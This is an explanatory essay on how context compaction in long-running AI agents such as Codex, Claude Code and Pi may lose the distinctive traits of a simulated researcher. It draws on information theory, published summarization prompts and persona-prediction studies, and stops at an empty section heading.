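# What Context Compaction Does to a Simulated Person in a Long-Running AI Agent

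## How agents condense their history, and where a simulated person is stored

Context compaction lets an AI agent keep working after its history has grown too long for its language model to read at once. A program replaces the history with a shorter text, usually a summary written by a model, and the agent continues from there. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this routinely. When an agent is simulating a particular person, a summary good enough to continue the work may still leave out what made the agent resemble that person. No published study appears to have compacted such a simulation partway through a job and then tested it again. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related questions, such as what summaries of ordinary work leave out and how well models predict real people from full and shortened records.

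### The model, the scaffold and the context window

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. The program around the model is also called a scaffold.

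The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to assemble the whole input each time. The input starts with the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions about the model's role and rules, which runs to several hundred lines in Codex. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the history, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the result of every action so far. An operator who wants the agent to act as a particular person would normally put the standing description of that person, called the persona prompt, in the system prompt.

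As an agent runs, only its history grows. Context windows have become larger, and current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, but Anthropic notes that compaction works the same way at that size. There is also a reason to compact long before the window is full, because models reason less well as their input gets longer, an effect known as context rot. Tirmazi and colleagues say the usable limit is often well below the nominal one.

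### One compaction, step by step

As an agent works, its scaffold counts tokens and compacts the history when the count passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives a default threshold of 100,000 tokens for compaction that runs inside a developer's own program, and Anthropic's *Compaction* gives 150,000 for the version on Anthropic's servers. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compacts once the input fills 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

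The scaffold then requests a summary. Codex sends the model the entire conversation with a fixed summarization prompt. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains that Pi, an open coding agent, sends the older messages in a separate request, with a system prompt that makes the model a summarization assistant instead of a coding expert. In a scaffold built like Pi, the model would therefore not be playing the simulated person while it summarized her history. Several scaffolds also let the operator choose a cheaper model to write the summary.

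The summary then replaces the history. In a worked example from Anthropic, more than fifty exchanges totaling nearly 100,000 tokens are reduced to a single message of two or three thousand tokens, with headings for the task, progress, discoveries, next steps and a few user preferences. Most of that is task state, the information an agent needs to continue, including decisions and open problems.

After compaction, the agent continues from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the summary. Some scaffolds also keep the most recent part of the conversation word for word. By default, Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens, which Earendil estimates to be roughly 5 to 20 turns.

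The full transcript usually remains in storage, but the agent no longer works from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing an 800,000-token history into a new 100,000-token summary for each query would cost about $13 a time with Claude Fable 5, and that each summary would take 26 minutes just to write. Deployed agents therefore carry the summary forward, and the next compaction works on a history that already begins with a summary. Later compactions can only discard more, so a single compaction is the most favourable case. Inspect reduces this further loss a little by detecting an existing summary and summarizing only what came after it.

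The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the gradual loss of details that occur rarely in the record. In Du's invented example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly survives one summary but is gone by the third. Du likens this to reported problems in deployed assistants. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early conversation among the poorer uses for compaction.

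### Clearing, trimming and writing things down

Summarizing is one of several ways to keep the input small, and the others treat a person's words differently.

| Method | What leaves the context | What keeps its original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | All of the history, or all but the latest turns | The system prompt and any turns the scaffold retains |
| Clearing old tool outputs | File contents, search results and sometimes old reasoning | The agent's own messages |
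| Dropping old turns | The oldest messages, entirely | The remaining messages |
| Writing memory files | Nothing, until another method runs | Any passage the agent copied out exactly |

Clearing seems to be the least destructive option when it removes only tool results. By default, Anthropic's interface replaces all but the three most recent tool results with placeholders, so everything the agent said remains. But many models also write private reasoning before they answer, and Inspect's clearing method removes old reasoning before any tool output. This is probably sensible for a coding agent, but a simulated researcher's way of thinking may have been most visible in that reasoning.

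Dropping old turns is cruder. Inspect's version keeps 80% of the conversation and discards the oldest part, with no summary in its place.

A memory file is a text outside the context window that the agent writes and can read later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends using memory files together with compaction, so that the files preserve whatever "must survive summarization". This works only for what the agent chose to record, and only if the agent opens the file again.

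An operator can read a memory file or Pi's summaries, which are kept as plain text. But OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that is not intended for human readers. Someone running a simulated person on it could not read the item to check how much of the person was preserved, and would have to judge from the agent's later behaviour.

### Why anyone would simulate a researcher for days

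The motive for simulating a researcher is a shortage of people who do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what humans intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, that it may have to happen very fast, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. A model that could apply one trusted researcher's judgement to more problems than she has time for would relieve some of that shortage.

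johnswentworth, in *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, put the case for copying people bluntly. The simulation is "not going to do any worse than the researchers would have done", and it may run faster than real time. He assumes for the sake of argument that training produces a model with no hidden aims of its own. Most of his post concerns limits. Useful research is by definition unlike anything already written, and the further a model has to reach beyond its training text, the less safe or reliable the imitation becomes. He still rates the idea as the best of a bad lot.

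Other papers make related claims about imitation in general. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested that agents trained to imitate people might act as research assistants and help scale up other alignment work, though even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that the safety benefit comes from such a model trying to produce only the outputs of safe humans. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that advanced imitators of humans would risk causing human extinction.

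The promise that a simulation will do no worse than the researcher holds only while it still behaves like her. An agent that remembers her project but has reverted to the model's ordinary opinions might still do good research, but people's trust in her would give them no reason to trust it. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service*, a proposal to build digital replicas of alignment researchers, suggested asking the replica and the researcher the same questions, comparing their answers, and having the researcher rate the replica. If the replica then works for a week, a good score at the start applies only to its state before the first compaction.

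### What makes the simulation this person and not another

The example throughout is an invented researcher, Dorota Kessel. She has published a dozen papers on alignment and has almost no public profile. Her colleagues trust her judgement and can name three unusual things about it.

- She believes that findings about the inner workings of small models almost never carry over to large ones. Most people in her field think this too pessimistic.
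- Given a free week, she would rather rerun somebody's failed experiment than start a new one.
- When an argument persuades her, she replaces its conclusion with the opposite and checks whether the same premises support that nearly as well.

These are a belief, a priority and a reasoning habit. Together they make up Kessel's individual-specific detail, which is whatever sets her apart from a typical person of the same background. It excludes traits she shares with her colleagues, such as knowing the standard literature, worrying about deceptive models and writing careful reports. A model told only to act as an alignment researcher would show all of those traits anyway.

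Descriptions of people easily stop at that level. Many people would fit the description in the sample prompt from *Project MIRI as a Service*, for example. It casts the model as the world's top alignment expert, who agrees that misaligned AI is a global risk, expects self-improving AI before 2030, has a security background and tries to think rationally, step by step.

Individual-specific detail also differs from task state, even when the two are related. Kessel's decision on Tuesday to rerun an old experiment is task state, and any competent summary would record it. Her inclination to make the same kind of choice about a different experiment on Friday is part of her character. A reader of the summary would have to infer that inclination from the one decision or find it somewhere else.

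### Four places to keep her

A commenter under johnswentworth's post described an arrangement that resembles compaction. The simulated researcher wakes up repeatedly at the same moment, with a written record of all previous work but no memory of doing it. The researcher is intact each time, so only the work has to be recovered from the notes. An agent built on a language model isn't guaranteed to keep the simulated person intact. After each compaction, Kessel herself has to be recovered too, and there are four possible sources.

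A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can store a well-documented person. johnswentworth imagines prompting a GPT model for one of his own posts from 2050, which assumes the model has already learned his style from his writing. *Project MIRI as a Service* proposes strengthening the simulation by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on everything the person has written. Compaction doesn't change the weights. But they are little help in simulating Kessel unless someone fine-tunes a model on her work, because a dozen specialist papers are a tiny part of any training set.

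The persona prompt also survives if it is in the right place. Claude Code leaves the system prompt unchanged because, as Anthropic explains, it is not part of the message history. Inspect preserves system messages and the original input messages. Anthropic's in-program version replaces the entire message history, so an operator who put Kessel's description in the opening message instead of the system prompt would lose its exact text at the first compaction. The documentation shows which words remain in the context, but only experiments can show whether an intact description is enough to keep the agent acting like her.

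The source material on disk includes Kessel's papers and letters, any memory files, and perhaps a long interview. Compaction leaves these files unchanged but removes the copies the agent had read into its context, and scaffolds differ in what they restore. Claude Code automatically restores the project's main instruction file, a practice called re-injection. It also re-reads up to five other files, choosing the most recently modified, though according to Anthropic any file above 5,000 tokens comes back only as a reference to its location. These rules suit code, but a 20,000-token interview with Kessel would return as a file name at best. Since nobody edits an interview during a run, scripts the agent had changed more recently would probably take its place.

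The accumulated history holds everything that has happened since the run began, including the arguments Kessel inverted, her reasons for dropping a line of work, and any corrections from a colleague who told the agent that she would never accept such a result. It also holds her changes of mind. The real Kessel would revise some opinions during a week of research, and a faithful simulation should too, but a persona prompt written before the run can't contain those revisions.

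Summarizing changes this history but not the weights, the system prompt or the files. The damage it can do therefore depends on how much of the person is stored only in the history. For a famous researcher with decades of public writing, a detailed persona prompt and a two-day task, the history may add little beyond the work itself. Summarizing can do more damage to Kessel, particularly if her operators began with one paragraph of description and spent three days teaching the agent, by correction and example, to think as she does.

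## The theoretical argument that a task summary loses the person

If an agent has learned something about Dorota Kessel only from its history, compaction removes it from the context unless the summary includes it. Information theory describes how the best possible summary of a fixed length divides its space, and what happens when someone summarizes a summary. Together, these results make a reasonable case that a summary written for the task will drop her character first, though this argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real agent.

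### Space goes to whatever the error measure penalizes

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory deals with compression that loses information. A writer describes some quantities in a limited number of bits, and a reader reconstructs them from the description. The rate is the length of the description. The distortion measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and whoever sets up the problem chooses how to calculate it. The theory gives the smallest average distortion possible at a given rate.

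Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, consider quantities that follow a bell curve, with squared error as the distortion. Before reading anything, the reader's best guess for a quantity is its average, and the expected squared error of that guess is the variance. Each bit used to describe the quantity divides this error by four. When several independent quantities share a fixed number of bits, the best plan uses a cut-off. Quantities with a variance above the cut-off get enough bits to bring their expected error down to it. The rest get no bits, so the reader still guesses their averages.

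The average value of a character trait is the one a typical person has. If a summary leaves out one of Kessel's opinions, the agent reading it will probably hold an ordinary alignment researcher's opinion instead.

Plain squared error treats every quantity alike. A weighted version multiplies each error by a number that reflects how much it matters. Binia, in *On the Rate Distortion Function of Certain Sources*, credits such weights to Sakrison, who wanted to protect a signal's "fine and more fragile features" from compression that would otherwise remove them. The weighted problem turns out to be the ordinary one with each variance multiplied by its weight, so the best allocation is:

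Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(wᵢσᵢ² / θ))

- Rᵢ is the number of bits the summary spends on fact i.
- wᵢ is the weight, or how much a squared error in fact i costs compared with the same error in another fact.
- σᵢ² is the variance, which expresses how uncertain the reader is about fact i before reading the summary.
- θ is the cut-off, which moves up or down until the bits for all the facts add up to the space available.

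### Two task facts and two character facts

Suppose a summary has to cover four independent facts, each with a variance of 1. Two concern the task, such as how many runs are complete and what failure rate they showed. The other two concern Kessel, such as how strongly she doubts that small-model findings carry over and how strongly she prefers rerunning an old experiment to starting a new one. Each task fact has a weight of 1 and each fact about Kessel has a weight of 0.04, so a mistake about Kessel counts a twenty-fifth as much as an equal mistake about the task.

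| Total space | Bits for each task fact | Bits for each character fact | Squared error left in each task fact | Squared error left in each character fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 4.64 bits | 2.32 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 6 bits | 2.66 | 0.34 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
| 10 bits | 3.66 | 1.34 | 0.006 | 0.156 |

With 4 bits, each task fact gets 2, which puts the cut-off at 0.0625. Each character fact has a weighted variance of 0.04, which is below the cut-off, so it gets no bits and the reader learns nothing new about Kessel. The character facts start to receive bits only when the cut-off falls to 0.04, at which point each task fact has about 2.32 bits, for a total of about 4.64. The four facts share any further bits equally, so each character fact always has about 2.32 fewer bits than each task fact.

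Leaving Kessel out at 4 bits is the correct choice by this measure. The weighted error is 0.205 when the summary omits her, but would be 0.52 if the writer gave each of the four facts one bit. Training or instructing a summarizer to do its job better would therefore not help Kessel if the measure still gave her so little weight.

The weights are invented, and real summaries have room for far more than 10 bits, but they also have far more to cover. With a hundred task facts like these, the character facts would get no bits until the summary reached about 232 bits. A summary of several thousand tokens could easily include a paragraph about Kessel, but whether it does depends on how finely the summarizer describes the task first.

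These figures also assume an ideal summarizer. According to Cover and Thomas, describing a single quantity on its own in one bit leaves an error of about 36% of its variance, where the theoretical minimum is 25%. Deployed summarizers can be much further from the ideal. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item had been on the list. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did substantially better in the same amount of space.

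### Who sets the weights

No scaffold gives its summarizer a table of weights. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) treats agent memory as a rate–distortion problem in which the distortion is the loss on later tasks. The summarizer can't calculate that loss because it writes before anyone knows what those tasks will be. Agent memory systems almost always substitute a language model's own judgement of what is important. The weight on Kessel's character is therefore implicit in that judgement and in the instructions that shape it.

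There is some reason to expect a low weight. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that summaries keep what is salient and makes a coherent story, while later questions often depend on details that seemed minor at the time, such as rejected options. Kessel's reason for abandoning an approach is one such detail. It no longer affects the project once she has moved on, but it may be the history's best evidence of how she thinks.

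*SUMONE* (2026) describes a summarizer trained with a different error measure, one that doesn't depend on success at the task. The method hides part of the original history and rewards a summary for making the hidden part easier to reconstruct. Kessel's remarks would count under this measure even though they are irrelevant to the next step. But most of a working agent's history is about the work, so most of the reward would probably still come from summarizing the work.

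### Why a second summary cannot bring her back

The data-processing inequality covers what happens over several compactions. Suppose the only route from the real Kessel to the agent's present context is this chain:

Kessel → history → first summary → second summary

Each item is produced from the one before it, without any other access to Kessel. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality then gives:

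I(Kessel; history) ≥ I(Kessel; first summary) ≥ I(Kessel; second summary)

Tulsiani (2025) proves the result in a few lines in *Information and Coding Theory*. Someone with both the history and the first summary knows no more about Kessel than someone with the history alone, because the summary contains nothing about her from elsewhere. Taking the history away can't add knowledge, so the summary alone reveals at most as much about her as the history did. The same reasoning applies to the next step.

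The two sides of the inequality can be equal. In Tulsiani's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias many times and records only the number of heads, which reveals as much about the bias as the full list of tosses. A summary could in principle reveal as much about Kessel as the text it replaces, so the inequality doesn't require a loss, though it does rule out recovering lost information from the summary alone. The reason to expect a loss is the low weight on her character.

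Colaco and Lahjouji derive a minimum error rate that applies to any reader of the summary, so even a better model can't get below it. If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers and the summary holds 4 bits, their formula gives an error rate of at least 50%. This example assumes that the reader doesn't already know something about Kessel that makes some answers more likely than others.

Experiments on ordinary facts suggest that repeated summarizing causes much of the loss. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small model read a long document containing twelve facts while repeatedly overwriting its memory with a new summary. At the end, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, compared with about 95% when it could search an archive of the original text. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes agents that passed 300-character notes to successors. Writing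 a single note from the full record caused some loss, but in the test worlds with the heaviest losses, rewriting notes from earlier notes accounted for 70% of the loss with one model and 82% with another. Neither experiment involved a simulated person, and 300 characters is a much tighter limit than in normal compaction.

### What breaks the chain

A second compaction also covers the work done since the first. If the agent did that work from the first summary alone, the work can contain no information about Kessel that the summary lacked.

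Re-injection changes this because a persona prompt that the scaffold restores unchanged bypasses every summary. The context always holds at least as much information about Kessel as the prompt does, however many compactions take place. The model's weights, a colleague's correction or a fresh reading of one of her papers can also add information from outside the summaries.

These routes also affect how space is allocated. The variance in the formula is the reader's remaining uncertainty, and a trait stated clearly in the persona prompt leaves very little, so an ideal summarizer would give that trait no space. The training method in *SUMONE* works this way, since it evaluates a summary by what it adds to the text that stays in the context, including the system instructions. Likewise, Colaco and Lahjouji point out that facts already stored in a model's weights need no space in its memory.

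The start of the chain is also complicated, because a model imitating Kessel wrote the history, not Kessel herself. The history can therefore contain no information about the real woman beyond what came from the persona prompt, the model's weights, the papers the agent opened and the corrections it received. If the operators restored all of those after each compaction, the agent would lose no information about her, even with a poor summary.

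Opinions that the simulated Kessel formed during the run could still disappear, but they are facts about the simulation and may not match what the real Kessel would have concluded. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of drawing conclusions from information. An agent that had spent a day working out what her pessimism implied for a new problem might have to repeat that work from the same prompt, and could reach a different answer.

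### Correlated traits, new work and summaries in character

The worked example assumes that the four facts are independent. People's traits are usually correlated, which is probably the best reason to expect a smaller loss. For correlated quantities, Cover and Thomas apply the same cut-off to independent combinations of them. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) describes this step as turning correlations into differences in variance. A few combinations then account for most of the variation, and describing them takes few bits.

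If ten traits each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, they share a common component that accounts for 5.5 of the total variance of 10. Encoding that component with one bit removes 41% of the squared error across all ten traits, while one bit spread over ten independent traits would remove only 13%.

Character can be correlated with the task in the same way. If one of Kessel's preferences had a correlation of 0.6 with a task fact, two bits used to record that fact would remove about a third of the error in the preference, even if the summary contained nothing about her. At a correlation of 0.2, they would remove less than 4%.

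Language models seem able to use such correlations. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions and asked the models to answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations among the models' answers closely followed those among the people's answers (R² above 0.88). The models' reasoning typically began with a short summary of the personality, and giving a model that summary instead of the 20 answers worked about as well.

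But the models also exaggerated the correlations. With Gemini 2.5 the slope was 1.42, so two traits that correlate at 0.30 among people would correlate at roughly 0.43 in its answers. The models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals best, and Liu and colleagues think the models may be filtering out noise in how people fill in questionnaires. This could improve predictions for most people but worsen them for someone who really departs from the usual pattern.

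The same problem appears in the ten-trait calculation. Once one bit encodes the common component, the remaining variation is in how each person departs from it, for instance by being high on nine traits and low on the tenth. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows that under very heavy compression only the largest component receives any bits. Correlation therefore helps most with the parts of a person that follow a pattern, and individual-specific detail largely doesn't follow one.

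Studies of opinions find a similar limit. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) found that giving an agent one of a person's real opinions brought its views closer to that person's on related topics, but not on distant ones. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that demographic information was more useful for predicting views on politics and religion, while a person's earlier opinions were more useful for idiosyncratic subjects such as sports and entertainment. An agent told that Kessel distrusts findings from small models might infer that she likes to rerun experiments, but it would have little reason to infer that she tests arguments by reversing their conclusions.

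Another objection is that a summary doesn't need to preserve character, because character will soon reappear in the agent's work. A forgotten test result may be gone for good, but an agent that still has Kessel's habit of reversing conclusions will use it on the next argument, adding a fresh example to the history. This holds for habits that come up often and have a surviving source, such as the persona prompt. But if the agent lost the habit at the first compaction, its later work won't show it, and the next summarizer will have only an ordinary researcher's reasoning to summarize.

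The model might also write the summary in character. If the scaffold leaves the persona prompt in place during summarization, the model may choose what to include as Kessel would. It could list a failed experiment as the obvious next step, for a reason few of her colleagues would give. Her priorities would then affect the weights in the formula, and the summary would carry information about her without describing her. The effect would probably be weaker in a scaffold like Pi, where the model writes as a summarization assistant, or wherever fixed headings determine most of the content.

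### Measuring how much of her remains

Since the theory doesn't settle how large the loss is, someone has to measure it, and plain accuracy is a poor measure. Suppose Kessel answers 100 questions about research. A model told only to answer as an alignment researcher matches 80 of her answers, because she agrees with her colleagues about most things. With her full record it matches 90, and with a summary 82. Going from 90 to 82 looks like a modest decline, but the summary has lost most of what the record added. The share kept shows this:

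share kept = (summary − generic) / (full − generic)

The model answers the same questions three times. "Full" is its score with the full record, "summary" is its score with the summary, and "generic" is its score with only a description of a typical person of the same background. In the example, the share kept is (82 − 80) / (90 − 80), or 20%. A value of 1 means the summary is as useful as the record, 0 means it is no better than the generic description, and a negative value means it is worse than that description.

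Generic answers can be hard to beat. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions and tested the simulations on 164 new outcomes.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
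| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close each answer is to the person's own. The correlation measures how well the simulation predicts which people will answer higher or lower than others, so it is much more sensitive to individual differences. If we treat the demographic description as a very short summary, and the prompt with nothing about the person as the baseline, the description's share kept is about 86% by accuracy but 56% by correlation.

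The formula also becomes unstable when the full record adds little to the baseline, so the share kept then means little. A summary with an accuracy of 0.745 would keep 79% of the full record's advantage over the prompt with no personal information. With demographics as the baseline, the same summary's share would be −50%, because the full record's advantage is only 0.002, which Peng and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

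An average can also hide failures with unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on their posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. For Kessel, the most useful questions would be those on which she and her colleagues disagree, because the full record's advantage is larger and easier to measure on those questions.

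If the persona prompt survives compaction, a test also needs to score the agent with the prompt but no summary. Otherwise, a high share kept might come entirely from the prompt and be wrongly credited to the summary.

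## What deployed scaffolds tell the summarizer to keep

The instruction a model is given for writing a summary is the best available sign of what the summary will favour. Some developers publish these instructions, and users have extracted others from the programs. They show what the developers want to preserve, but the summaries may differ because a model can omit things it was told to include or add things nobody requested.

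### The instructions compared

OpenAI's short instruction for Codex tells the summarizer to include current progress and key decisions; important context, constraints or user preferences; the remaining steps; and any data or examples the work still needs. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instruction, and sam-saffron-jarvis (*Codex compression/compaction*, 2026) found the same text in the program's source code.

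Anthropic asks for more detail when compaction runs inside a developer's program than when it runs on Anthropic's own servers. In the developer version, the model should record decisions with their rationale, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed, under the heading for discoveries. A final heading covers the user's preferences, non-obvious details of the field, and any promises the agent made. The server default is a single paragraph requesting anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

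Claude Code's instruction has headings for errors and the user's feedback on them, all of the user's messages, pending tasks and current work. Earendil compares a good summary in Pi to a shift-handover briefing, and asks for sections on the goal, progress and key decisions. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI has the model write a structured snapshot in XML, a format with labelled fields. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has the model summarize its previous work.

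| Scaffold | Messages that stay word for word | What the agent gets besides the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with a readable summary | The latest user messages, up to 20,000 tokens | Standing instructions, working directory, date, permissions |
| Anthropic, in a developer's program | None | System prompt |
| Anthropic, on its servers | Recent turns, if the developer arranges it | System prompt and anything the developer adds |
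| Claude Code, full compaction | None | System prompt, project instructions, up to five recent files |
| OpenCode, as Salle and colleagues ran it | None | System prompt and an instruction to continue |
| Pi | About 20,000 tokens of recent conversation | System prompt |

Codex preserves what people tell a simulated person better than what that person says. If a colleague tells an agent simulating Dorota Kessel that she would never accept some result, the correction is a user message, so Codex keeps its exact words until newer messages use up the 20,000 tokens. Kessel's own arguments are the agent's messages, which the summary replaces. Claude Code's heading for user messages has a similar effect, although the model writes the list under it and may shorten it.

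### Whether a compliant summary would mention Kessel

Suppose the agent, acting as Kessel, has spent three days on a project. It set aside a promising result because it came from a small model, and chose to rerun a colleague's failed experiment. It also dropped one line of argument after finding that the same premises supported the opposite conclusion almost as well.

A summary could meet all of Codex's requirements by recording that three reruns are complete and two remain, that the agent has excluded the small-model result, and that the user wants plots as PDF files. An agent could finish the experiment from that summary without learning why Kessel had chosen it. The table gives a judgement of where each of her three traits might appear under each set of instructions.

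| Instruction | Her doubt about small models | Her preference for reruns | Her habit of reversing conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | If the model considers it important context | As a decision, probably without the preference behind it | Unlikely |
| Anthropic, in a developer's program | Likely, as the rationale for a decision | As a decision, perhaps with a reason | Possible, as the reason an approach failed |
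| Anthropic, on its servers | Possible, as a "learning" | Possible, as a "learning" | Possible, as a "learning" |
| Claude Code | If a user's message or feedback mentions it | As current work or a pending task | If a user's message or feedback mentions it |
| Pi | If the model explains the decision | As a decision | Unlikely |

Anthropic's request for rationales is the most promising instruction in these texts. It would probably produce a sentence such as "excluded because small-model findings rarely carry over", which states Kessel's belief in general terms. But "excluded because the model was too small" would also satisfy the request, and it would help the agent much less with the next case.

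Several of the instructions mention the user's preferences. In a simulation, the user is the operator and Kessel is the agent, so that part of the summary will record the operator's preferences, such as which file formats to use. Constraints also come from the user, and experiments have found that they can be lost even when the instructions ask for them. The Codex, Anthropic, Claude Code and Pi instructions don't ask for the agent's own views or how it reasons. Anthropic's line about promises comes closest, since a promise concerns how the agent means to behave. The OpenCode and Gemini CLI instructions also ask for an account of the work.

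This is a sensible design for a coding agent, whose opinions come from its weights and system prompt and don't need to be in the summary. Operators of a simulated person can usually change the summarization prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI accept a custom one, and Pi accepts an extension that supplies one. On Anthropic's servers the custom prompt completely replaces the default, so an operator who wants to keep Kessel's beliefs also has to ask for the state of the work.

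### A summary for "another LLM"

Codex asks the summarizer for "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". It then adds a fixed preface telling the agent that "another language model started to solve this problem" and inviting it to use the summary in its own analysis. The preface also describes the summary as an account of the other model's "thinking process", although Codex never asks the summarizer for one. sam-saffron-jarvis found that Codex stores the preface and summary together as a user message, so they reach the model in the same form as a note from the operator.

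In Anthropic's in-program version, by contrast, the model writes the summary for itself "or another instance of yourself". In Anthropic's worked example, the summary appears as one of the agent's own messages.

No experiment appears to have tested how this difference affects a first-person character, so the effect can only be inferred. In her own notes, Kessel might write "I don't trust this, because it comes from a small model." In a handoff to another model, this could become "the small-model result is excluded", which keeps her conclusion but no longer expresses a belief the reader is supposed to share. An agent with a detailed persona prompt might read the notes as Kessel would read a colleague's, and form the same opinion again. An agent with only a sentence or two of description would have more reason to treat her opinions as somebody else's.

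The wording could also help Kessel. Someone briefing a stranger has to explain assumptions they would leave out of their own notes, and her pessimism is one of those assumptions.

Coding agents sometimes fail to recognize their own past work. Yang and colleagues describe one that found some of its own earlier code, assumed the problem was already solved, and kept that assumption for the rest of the session. The agent could have recovered the missing information from the files with ordinary tools, but it had no sign that anything was missing. An agent that had lost Kessel's habit of reversing conclusions would be in much the same position, because nothing would alert it that the habit was gone.

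Scaffolds also differ in whether Kessel writes the summary herself. Codex adds its summary request to the existing conversation and sends it to the same model. OpenAI explains that an operator can replace Codex's built-in instructions with a file. A persona prompt in that file should still apply while the model writes the summary. In *Claude Code compaction deep dive v2.1.68*, sam-saffron-jarvis found that Claude Code uses a separate system prompt for summarizing, which makes the model a helpful AI assistant. Like Pi's summarization assistant, that writer would be describing Kessel's work as someone else's.

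### Compaction without readable text

Codex may not use its published instruction with OpenAI's own models. According to sam-saffron-jarvis, who read the code in March 2026, Codex sends those conversations to OpenAI's compaction service and uses the published instruction only with other providers' models. This conflicts with Tirmazi and colleagues' account of version 0.125.0, which describes the same mechanism for every model.

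The service returns an encrypted item, and Codex saves an empty text in place of a summary. The forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, which said that every user message stays word for word and the encrypted item replaces the agent's messages, tool results and reasoning. OpenAI now says that the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that the new context can include some of the old messages. It also says that after automatic compaction, the service restores the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format exactly.

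An operator who can't read the item may not be able to influence its contents either. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting that overrides Codex's compaction prompt, but according to sam-saffron-jarvis, the request to the service has no field for that prompt. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", but doesn't show them what a particular compaction removed.

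The remaining option is to question the agent. One developer in the forum thread asked about material that by then existed only in the encrypted item and reported completely accurate answers, but this was a single informal trial about facts. An operator could run a more careful test with OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint, which returns a context that the caller passes to the next request. The operator could ask test questions in one copy of that context and continue the job from another, so the questions wouldn't affect the work.

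UK AISI recommends an automatic compaction mode for most uses of Inspect. This mode tries the provider's own compaction first and falls back on a written summary, so researchers could end up with unreadable states without choosing them. Anyone using Inspect to study a simulated person on an OpenAI model would need to select the summary mode to get readable text.

### Old reasoning

Kessel's habit of reversing her conclusions would probably show most in the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking blocks, because her finished messages might give only the argument she settled on.

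Developers can have Anthropic's service clear old thinking without summarizing anything. By default, this method keeps only the current turn's thinking. Tool results don't end a turn, so an agent that works alone for hours keeps all of its reasoning. A new user message does end the turn, so if a colleague wrote to correct Kessel, the service would clear the reasoning that led to the mistake.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a thinking block from a recent Claude model works only if the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are unchanged since the model produced it. Otherwise the request fails or the service drops the block. A summary changes the earlier messages, so turns that a scaffold keeps word for word can still lose their thinking. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says these turns can keep their thinking under certain conditions if the developer requests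 compaction on demand from Anthropic, but not if the developer's own program writes the summary. A custom prompt sent to Anthropic's version would therefore be safer for Kessel's operators than a summarizer of their own.

The restriction also makes it disruptive to edit a persona prompt during a run. If Kessel changed her mind on Wednesday and her operators updated the system prompt, all her earlier thinking would become unusable. They could add a message about the new belief instead, but that message would be part of the history, and the next compaction could drop it.

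Saving the full transcript doesn't solve this problem, because thinking blocks are encrypted and, as Anthropic notes, someone inspecting the transcript can't see their contents. Operators who later used it to write a better description of Kessel would have her messages and actions but not the reasoning inside those blocks.

Some evidence suggests that old reasoning contains information that summaries need. Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before summarizing and tested agents on PaperBench, which requires them to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The experiment used three papers with two runs each, and it measured the quality of the work, so it can't show whether an agent's manner of thinking changed.

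### Summer Yue's inbox

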